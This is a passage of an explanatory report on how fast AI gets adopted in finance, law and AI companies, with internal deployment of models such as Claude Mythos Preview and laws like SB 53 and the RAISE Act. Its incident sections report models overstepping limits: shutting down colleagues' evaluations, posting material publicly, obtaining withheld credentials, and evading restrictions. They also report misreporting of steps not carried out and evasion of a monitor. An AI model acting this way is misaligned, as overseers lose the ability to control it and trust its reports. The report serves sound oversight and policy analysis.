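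The new guidance is lighter in some respects. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the agencies can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew related documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

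The new guidance excludes generative AI and agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore have a familiar procedure for a model that predicts loan defaults, but none for a language model that drafts a loan officer's report. A bank could treat this gap as freedom, though a cautious one might apply the old procedure anyway because the agencies still expect it to choose suitable controls. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about generative AI and agents.

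### Duties to customers

Statutes and binding rules impose further duties, regardless of the guidance on models. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under the rules, failing to reach a qualifying score is expressly not a sufficient reason. A language model can easily write a plausible reason, but the lender must give the true one, so it can use a complex model only if it can identify what actually led to each refusal, such as high debt or a short credit history.

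In the United States, a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must act in that customer's best interest, taking account of their finances, goals and tolerance for risk. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, which means they must serve the client with care and loyalty throughout the relationship. But these rules allow software to do the work. Automated services that choose portfolios have operated for well over a decade, with the company registered as the adviser. Because a company can be authorised to give advice and is responsible for its software, finance has already solved a problem that US law firms and chatbot makers still face.

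Brokers must also preserve business communications, generally for at least three years. In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million after its staff discussed business on personal devices and messaging apps that the bank did not archive. A broker that lets staff write to customers with an AI assistant has to keep the messages and decide whether to keep the prompts and drafts too.

Supplier checks apply to almost anything a bank buys. US bank regulators said in 2023 that a bank should assess a supplier before signing a contract, negotiate rights to information, monitor the service and plan for the supplier's failure. The more the bank depends on the service, the more thorough the checks should be.

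How much of this applies depends on what the bank uses the AI for:

| Use | 2026 model risk guidance | Duties to customers | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant for the bank's programmers | Does not apply to generative AI | None directly | Supplier, security and code review |
| Statistical model that decides loan applications | Applies | True reasons for refusals, no unlawful discrimination | Application records, and supplier checks if bought |
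| Chatbot that recommends investments | Does not apply to generative AI | Best interest or fiduciary duty | Communication records, supervision, supplier checks |

Few rules specific to finance apply to a bank's use of a coding assistant. The reviewers of the bank's lending model still have to approve any code the assistant writes for it, but most of a bank's software does not decide who gets a loan. Once a bank has finished its supplier and security checks, much of its programming could therefore move to AI almost as quickly as it does at an AI company. Regulation explains delays in lending and advice much better than it explains delays in banks' back offices.

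### Clients, insurers and habit

Changing the law would remove only some of these frictions. If a state repealed its ban on the unauthorised practice of law, a chatbot maker could sell legal advice there. But a client could still forbid its law firm to put documents into an AI tool, and an insurer could still ask about the firm's AI controls or exclude some losses from its cover. Hourly billing would also remain, because it is a custom rather than a legal requirement.

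The categories overlap. A bank that hires a law firm has to check it as a supplier, so it may restrict the firm's use of AI partly to satisfy the bank's own regulators. The law firm sees only a client's demand, although the demand began with financial regulation. Insurers worry about AI because courts hold lawyers liable for mistakes. Regulation therefore affects law firms through more than the rules addressed to lawyers, but it doesn't explain every delay, because some firms see no profit in working faster.

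### Will professions use politics to slow AI?

Some people expect professionals to use politics to protect their work from AI. Their reasoning follows Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which explains why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Cheaper legal advice might save an average household too little each year for most people to campaign for it, while a lawyer who might lose a career has far more reason to lobby. Lawyers also have unusual influence over their own rules, because state supreme courts, whose judges are former lawyers, usually write them. Opponents of AI may not need new legislation if officials interpret existing powers broadly.

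The history of legal licensing gives this argument some support. Kalish recounts that in the mid-1800s several US states let almost anyone practise law. Early restrictions in Illinois were meant to protect clients from incompetent representatives. By 1917, when the state banned corporations from providing legal services, lawyers were also facing competition from companies that did legal work without them. The same rule can protect both clients and lawyers' income, which makes the motives hard to separate. In 2026 New York legislators advanced a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The bill might protect people from bad advice, and it would also benefit the professions.

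Opponents of AI in law and finance face pressure from AI companies, which have money and political influence of their own, and from governments worried about falling behind China. Businesses with large legal bills also each stand to gain a lot from cheaper advice. Recent decisions have been mixed. Colorado told some developers that it would not prosecute them, but within a year its legislature restated the ban on outside ownership. The bank agencies relaxed their guidance. Based on the record so far, slow and uneven change looks more likely than opponents blocking AI altogether.

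Resistance from professionals would help AI companies adopt AI sooner than other fields only if it stayed within the professions. A campaign to keep chatbots out of courtrooms has no direct effect on researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI, but a broader backlash over lost jobs could lead to limits on AI development, which would slow the AI companies too.

### Could AI reduce the cost of compliance?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will make many rules cheaper to follow. The paper cites an estimate that financial crime compliance costs $61 billion a year in the United States and Canada. Much compliance work is done on computers, so agents could track changes in the law, turn them into internal procedures, write reports, train staff and answer regulators' questions. The paper is mainly about regulating AI companies, but its reasoning also applies to banks and law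 firms. An agent could document a lending model and run most of its validation tests. It could also check whether every case cited in a brief exists, and Charlotin has already built an automated checker of this kind.

Some requirements would remain burdensome. The paper's examples are tasks that need human input and rules that impose a fixed waiting period. A lawyer's signature has value because a court can punish the person who signed, and faster AI does not change that. An independent review of a bank's model is also less valuable if the same AI system both built and approved the model.

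A bank has to approve a compliance agent before the agent can speed up other approvals, and it may be especially careful with a system that corresponds with its regulators. The first round of adoption could therefore be as slow as ever, with time savings arriving in later rounds. For new rules, the paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. These triggers could keep some new rules from slowing adoption, but they would not affect existing ones, such as bans on unauthorised practice or the duty to explain a refused loan.

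## What must an AI company do before its staff can use a new model?

Staff at an AI company can start using a new model before its training ends. Engineers save working copies of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots, at intervals during training. While training continues, the company can test a copy, give it to a few employees and then connect it to the tools that all staff use. The company mostly controls how long this takes.

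### From checkpoint to everyday tool

The most detailed public account of this process is the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and the tests Anthropic ran on it. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used to let staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then run it in coding agents, including in a mode that rarely stops to ask for approval.

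A company does not have to give all its staff access at once. Stix and colleagues describe three groups of users: the whole company, selected teams, or a few people such as its leaders. A small group limits the damage from an accident but finds fewer uses and fewer faults. Software companies have long had their own staff try unfinished products, a practice called "dogfooding".

Several requirements that hold up hospitals, law firms and banks do not arise when an AI company uses its own model for research:

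| Requirement | Hospital, law firm or bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Only licensed people may practise medicine or law | AI researchers need no licence |
| Client | A law firm may need a client's consent to enter confidential information | Researchers work mostly on the company's own code and experiments |
| Purchase | Supplier checks, a contract and a budget | The company already owns the model |
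| Outside customer | A wrong diagnosis or loan decision harms a patient or borrower | Most mistakes affect colleagues first |
| Outside approval | Many diagnostic tools need FDA clearance | Usually none |

The requirements for using a new model depend on the task as well as the employer. If Anthropic's lawyers use one to prepare a court filing, they have the same professional duties as lawyers anywhere else.

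### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be much more capable than earlier models. Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before making a model widely available to staff. During the review only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agents such as Claude Code, its coding tool. Specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and interpretability (what happens inside it) ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. The tests included:

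- simulated situations, run by another AI model, in which Mythos Preview had chances to misbehave
- a week of real requests from staff to coding agents, which the testers replayed to see what Mythos Preview would do
- checks on whether it could evade safeguards, or deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities
- attempts by security specialists to make it steal cryptographic keys or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model

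The testers found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and it refused to steal keys or weights even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitoring system detecting it. It also sometimes reported steps that it had not carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs that it had identified as wrong. Research leaders reviewed the results and lifted the block, and staff gained access on 24 February 2026.

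The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only after staff began using the model. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations across the company, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version posted an internal user's technical material on a public web page, against the user's wishes. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them.

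Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare and arose in long working sessions, which are hard to simulate. Keeping the group of testers small made the review safer but left out much of the variety of ordinary work. The one-day limit also encouraged testers to look for the most obvious problems. The company plans to repeat the review for future models and to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot.

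Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff gained access. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company offered it only to a few partners for cyber defence.

The review added only about a day to the adoption lag. Anthropic spent far longer on testing, but did most of it during training or while staff were already using the model. A hospital has to do more of its checking before anyone relies on a tool, because mistakes would harm patients. Anthropic could accept the risk more easily because most accidents would affect its own systems, although some, like the public post, reach further.

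### Rules at other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits the company to little because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

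The stricter rule became relevant only in 2026. In September, OpenAI designated a model, Astra, "Critical" for the first time, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had begun monitoring all of Astra's tool use in August, when it first suspected that the model would reach the threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. It covers released models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI may approve a model for internal use if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and it records its reasons.

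In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (July 2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment.

A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use instead of afterwards. It also recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override its safety advisers. Google DeepMind had by then extended its safety framework to internal deployment, but the index could not establish which body inside the company could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

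OpenAI has also suspended staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model, then in limited internal use, got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session.

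Companies may face additional checks earlier, during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to complete structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs for their most advanced models. OpenAI is still writing the framework. Such a rule could delay internal use by delaying the model checkpoints staff would use.

### How a model differs inside the company

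Employees may also use a different version of a model than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares internal and external use by configuration, access and applications.

Configuration means how the company has set up the model. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as permission to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Companies also keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, even harmful ones. These are useful for research because testers cannot measure how much a model knows about dangerous viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its tests for catastrophic risks.

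Most employees probably do not use helpful-only models for everyday work. In November 2025, two companies told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that staff had to apply to use these models, needed a legitimate research reason, and received access only for a limited time.

Customers use a model through a fixed interface, and the company limits and logs what they do. Some employees have more control and can change the model's standing instructions, connect it to other internal tools or have several models work together. The difference is one of degree, because customers who build their own software on a model can usually write standing instructions too.

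Applications are the tasks that people give the model. Inside the company, it can design experiments for the next model or analyse detailed user data, tasks the company would not normally give to an outsider's model.

Kwon and Casper mainly describe what companies can do, because outsiders see little of internal use. Incidents with Mythos Preview confirm part of their account. The model had enough access to Anthropic's systems to shut down colleagues' evaluations, and early versions several times obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld.

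### Why the builders integrate a model faster

Besides knowing a new model's weaknesses, an AI company's researchers control the code it will work on, so they can give the model access without first signing a contract with a supplier. Anthropic can run its automated tests on copies of its internal codebases and start them from real user sessions. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can also test it on its own patients' records, but it must first find the tool, agree terms and arrange to share the data.

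An AI company's larger advantage is that it can change the model when its staff find a fault. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents, and reports that the final version behaves much better. The researchers who tested Epic's sepsis model could publish its faults but couldn't fix them, because the model belonged to Epic.

An AI company can also train a model on its own tasks. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep adjusting an internal model with its own data, without waiting for a scheduled release, because no outside customers depend on it staying the same. The company can therefore do some of the integration while it is still training the model, whereas a hospital does this work after buying a tool. A medical device supplier might need a new clearance for a comparable change.

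These advantages are strongest in AI research. Knowing how Anthropic trained Claude helps a researcher design the next experiment, but it is much less useful to the company's accountants.

### What external release adds

Before releasing a model, AI companies often let outside groups test it. These groups include the UK government's AI Security Institute; METR, which studies how well AI can work on its own; and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to help collect published figures on how long these tests lasted.

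| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures may not be typical, because companies often do not say how long outside testers had. All are shorter than 20 working days, the period given as appropriate for most such tests in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outside testers generally cannot stop a release either. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken much more time, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

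Until recently, outside groups often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Staff may have been using earlier checkpoints for a long time by then. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the heads of several AI companies have now committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to employees'. These evaluators could examine internal use as it happens but would not necessarily delay it.

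*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal waiting period of at least ten days before companies can use a checkpoint of a substantially more capable model for anything except safety testing. The minimum could later rise to 90 days. Ten days would be ten times as long as Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview, but still far shorter than the FDA's usual review of a medical device.

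External release also requires stronger protection against misuse, because a company knows its employees but not most of its customers. Companies add filters, restrict what customers may do and train models to refuse harmful requests. The time this takes varies. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, then released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute.

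The company then needs enough computing power to serve millions of customers instead of a few thousand employees. It has to set prices, write documentation, prepare its support staff and keep each version stable enough that customers' own software continues to work. AI companies rarely publish how long these preparations take. A hospital usually can't start its own security review, contract negotiations and tests until they are finished.

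## Does any law govern how an AI company uses its own models?

Laws in California and the European Union already cover some of what an AI company does with a model before release, and New York's will do so from 1 January 2027. They require safety plans and reports, but none requires an official's approval before the company's staff start using a new model.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

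SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so staff use alone does not trigger the report that a company must publish with each new model. But a large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework, in which it explains how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

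Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

The company must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and mostly covers incidents that have already caused serious harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls outside a test, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most of the incidents with Claude Mythos Preview, such as the shutdown of colleagues' evaluations, would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents.

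SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave its staff that model after a 24-hour review. The law sets no minimum length for a review and no standard a model must meet.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, made risk assessments of internal models confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the bill's duties.

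### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires a similar framework and the same summaries of risks from internal use, which companies send to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

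The text published by the New York State Senate also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The company normally renews it every two years, not for each model, so the requirement does not lengthen the next model's adoption lag.

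A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. For example, if the framework promises a review before internal use, the company could be penalized for skipping it. The company can reduce this risk by promising less. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

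New York's new office has opened registration, and the state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

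Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers' compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory only a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

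### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reaches internal use less directly. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, took effect in August 2025 and apply once a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper set out how a model that only staff use could still qualify:

1. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use".
2. A company that connects a model to its internal tools and code has usually built such a system.
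3. A recital, which is a passage that guides interpretation of the Act, treats a model inside such a system as already on the market.

Nobody has tested this reading. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, though Kwon and Casper argue that a model used to speed up commercial development should not qualify for the exemption. The reading also applies only if the model is used inside the EU, so a company might avoid the Act for a time by restricting a new model to its American offices.

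Companies can show compliance by signing the EU AI Act's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents. But for a model used only internally, regulators mainly see a high-level safety framework, because the detailed report on the model's abilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market.

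The Act's penalties are much larger than those in the states. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
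| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes | Probably, if the use is in the EU |
| Regular reports on internal use | Quarterly risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Quarterly risk summaries to the Department of Financial Services | High-level safety framework to the EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
| Approval before internal use | No | No | No |

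### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them.

A bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of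 state laws to survive the midterm elections but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

A federal standard could leave internal use less regulated than it is now. If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal power that covered only public releases, companies would no longer have to send summaries about the models their staff use.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper examined these laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps: the laws' scope is unclear, their checks are fixed while the systems keep changing, and regulators lack information. Later changes have narrowed the information gap but left the other two largely open.

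Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so the scope of their laws is unclear. A company could give a model to 50 researchers for a month and call it testing. New York's final law kept the term undefined, although the new office can write rules and might clarify it. Testing is hard to separate from use anyway, because a model that helps design its successor is both in use and part of an experiment. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a model does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. A limit on the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, but it might not reflect how dangerous the use is.

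Checks at fixed intervals can miss changes made between them. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to disclose. The EU's code does better by requiring a new assessment after events such as the system gaining access to more tools, but the company still judges whether a change matters. Annual audits in Illinois will not solve this, because they are less frequent than the quarterly summaries.

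Regulators also struggle to find out which internal models exist. Customers and outside researchers notice the faults of a released model, but usually only staff see an internal one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask.

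New York's register will identify the companies but not their models. The Illinois audits should help more, because someone outside the company will check whether it follows its plan. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More officials would then see the same summaries, but they still couldn't verify them independently. Staff may be the best source of information, and SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the authorities.

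### Disclosure in AI, permission in medicine

Internal use is regulated, but the laws mainly add paperwork, most of which a company can do while its staff are already using the model, so they barely lengthen the adoption lag. The FDA can keep a diagnostic device off the market, but under SB 53 California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to approve or reject an internal model, and may receive a summary of its risks months after staff have started using it.

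Supporters of this approach doubt that detailed rules could keep up with changes in AI, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for that reason. The same argument would apply to AI in medicine, so regulating medical AI differently is easier to defend by pointing to the harm it could do to patients.

Other industries need permission long before they have a product to sell. US law provides several examples:

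| Activity | What the law generally requires first |
|---|---|
| Testing a new pesticide on more than ten acres of land | A permit from the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Working with certain dangerous pathogens | Registration of the laboratory and security checks on staff |
| Flying an experimental aircraft | A special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Testing a new drug on people | An application to the FDA, which has 30 days to object |

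Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed rules for these activities and for new chemicals, medical devices and nuclear reactor research. They focused on pathogens, chemicals and pesticides because harm from these, like harm from advanced AI, could spread quickly and be hard to reverse. The rules repeatedly require developers to assess risks, share safety information with selected people and limit who can handle the dangerous material.

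From this comparison the paper draws five recommendations for AI companies:

- Test a model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before using it internally.
- Decide who may use the model and for what, with security clearances if necessary.
- Set up one body to oversee decisions on internal use and a separate team to monitor it.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a safety report before internal use begins.
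- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

The comparison also has limits, because regulators leave much early research alone. A company can usually test a pesticide in a greenhouse without a permit. Running a model on an isolated computer resembles that greenhouse test, while running one that can post on the public web, as an early version of Mythos Preview did, is closer to a field trial.

### Proposals to restrict internal use

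A law could require safety tests before staff use a new model, for instance through the waiting period of ten to 90 days described earlier. Tests could catch hidden faults before they spread to the models it helps build. Kwon and Casper argue that the burden would be modest because companies already take similar precautions for customers.

A waiting period would not catch every problem. The worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only during ordinary work, so a longer wait might just have delayed its discovery. A strict rule could also hold up safety researchers who need to study the model.

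Even a 90-day wait would not change the order in the earlier example, which uses invented dates. AI companies would routinely use AI for research from May 2028 instead of February, still 20 months before law firms automated legal review. But the wait would apply to every new model, so staff would always be building the next one with help from an older model.

Another proposal would let a company's staff use a new model immediately but require the company to offer it to researchers at rival companies too. Those researchers might find dangerous faults that the developer had missed. The developer would also gain less from automating its research first, because competitors could use the same tool. AI companies care about this advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Claude Code ahead of GPT-5's launch.

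In the short term, however, sharing would probably speed up AI progress by helping companies that had fallen behind. It would also give more people access to powerful models. A company could evade the rule by charging rivals prohibitive prices or giving them a weaker version. It would also still want to build better coding models, because customers pay for them.

A ban on using AI to build better AI would slow AI companies' use of their own models the most. The case for a ban is that competition stops any one company from slowing down alone. About 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter warning that the world lacks the tools to slow progress deliberately. The letter asks only for the option to gain time, not for a ban.

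Legislators would also have to decide what to ban. A broad ban could outlaw the coding assistants that AI researchers already use. A ban only on research without human involvement would let a company automate nearly everything and keep one person nominally in charge. Regulators who do not know which internal models exist would have trouble enforcing either ban.

Restrictions in one country could also shift the lead in AI research to another. If only US companies had to stop automating research, Chinese companies could continue and catch up. A ten-day test would reduce the US lead only slightly, while an indefinite ban could eliminate it. An international agreement would reduce this problem, but each government would need to verify that the other was complying. Supporters of model sharing consider their rule easier to verify than most, because inspectors would only need to check that a model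 available to a company's own researchers was also available to foreign ones. Inspectors would still have to find any model that the company was hiding.

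## How large a head start does early internal access give?

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the public could not buy a comparable model until 9 June. This access gap, the difference between the models available to a company's staff and those available to outsiders, lasted three and a half months. The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts, how fast models are improving, and whether outsiders eventually get the same model with the same permissions.

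### Known intervals

AI companies rarely announce when their staff start using a model, so the known intervals begin at different points.

| Model | From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project already under way, November 2023 | Public release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Typical models of 2025 | End of training and tests | Public release | A few weeks |
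| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Staff access to Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Fable 5 | Suspension, 12 June 2026 | Return, 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
| Fable 5.1 | End of training data, June 2026 | Public release, 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In internal use by mid-July 2026 | No release planned | Open-ended |

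The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI still had to refine and test GPT-4 after pretraining, the long first stage of training, so its staff did not have the finished model for all seven months. The ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, start from the earliest date at which the project, then called Q*, is known to have existed. That is how long OpenAI is known to have had the method before selling a product based on it, but its staff may have had a useful model for much less of that time.

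By 2025, companies usually released models soon after they finished training and testing them, according to Buck and Anders. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from the summer of 2026, also describes waits of a few weeks, between models so similar that the wait hardly mattered. Neither post gives dates for the internal use of particular 2025 models, so the table's row for those models is an informed impression. Some customers wait slightly less than others. For example, a small group received Claude Opus 4.6 days before its February 2026 launch, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026).

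The Mythos interval is the best documented, though the model staff used first, Mythos Preview, is not the one the public later got, Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic found only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity and at working alone. The public therefore got in June roughly what Anthropic's staff had been using since February. Outsiders did not know about Mythos until late March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement. A new public model does not necessarily close the gap. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it conceded that the model was weaker than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

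Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the US government imposed export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it could not check nationality in real time. The company trained a new safeguard, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The public waited 127 days from February to Fable 5's return. Anthropic's announcement does not mention whether its own staff kept access, but the order could have covered many of them.

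The figure for Fable 5.1 is an upper limit. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff, so staff could not have had the finished model before then and may have had it for only a few weeks.

These intervals are short compared with the delays in medicine and law. In the earlier invented example, law firms took four years to adopt a model, so waiting another three and a half months to buy it would lengthen the total delay by only about 7%. The wait matters more to a rival AI company, or to anyone trying to keep up with AI research, because the leading company can spend those months building its next model.

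### Models without a release date

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026). Staff used the model heavily for coding, agents and generating data, and saw a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. If so, Model 2 is weak evidence of a new policy of withholding its best models, but staff still had a better tool than any customer could buy.

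How much better depends on the test. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index, or about one month of progress. On a test of whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers, the lead was much larger:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

The test, called CoBench, consists of 449 real research and development problems from inside Anthropic. The company estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85%, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Mythos Preview outscored its successor, so differences of a few points may not mean much. Model 2's lead of 12.5 points over Mythos 5 is more likely to reflect a real difference. thezvi suggests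 that Anthropic may have specialised Model 2 for internal work, in which case the access gap is wider in AI research than in other fields.

By November the reported gap was larger. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The companies have struggled to make these models safe enough to release. Staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and some want to stop training new ones.

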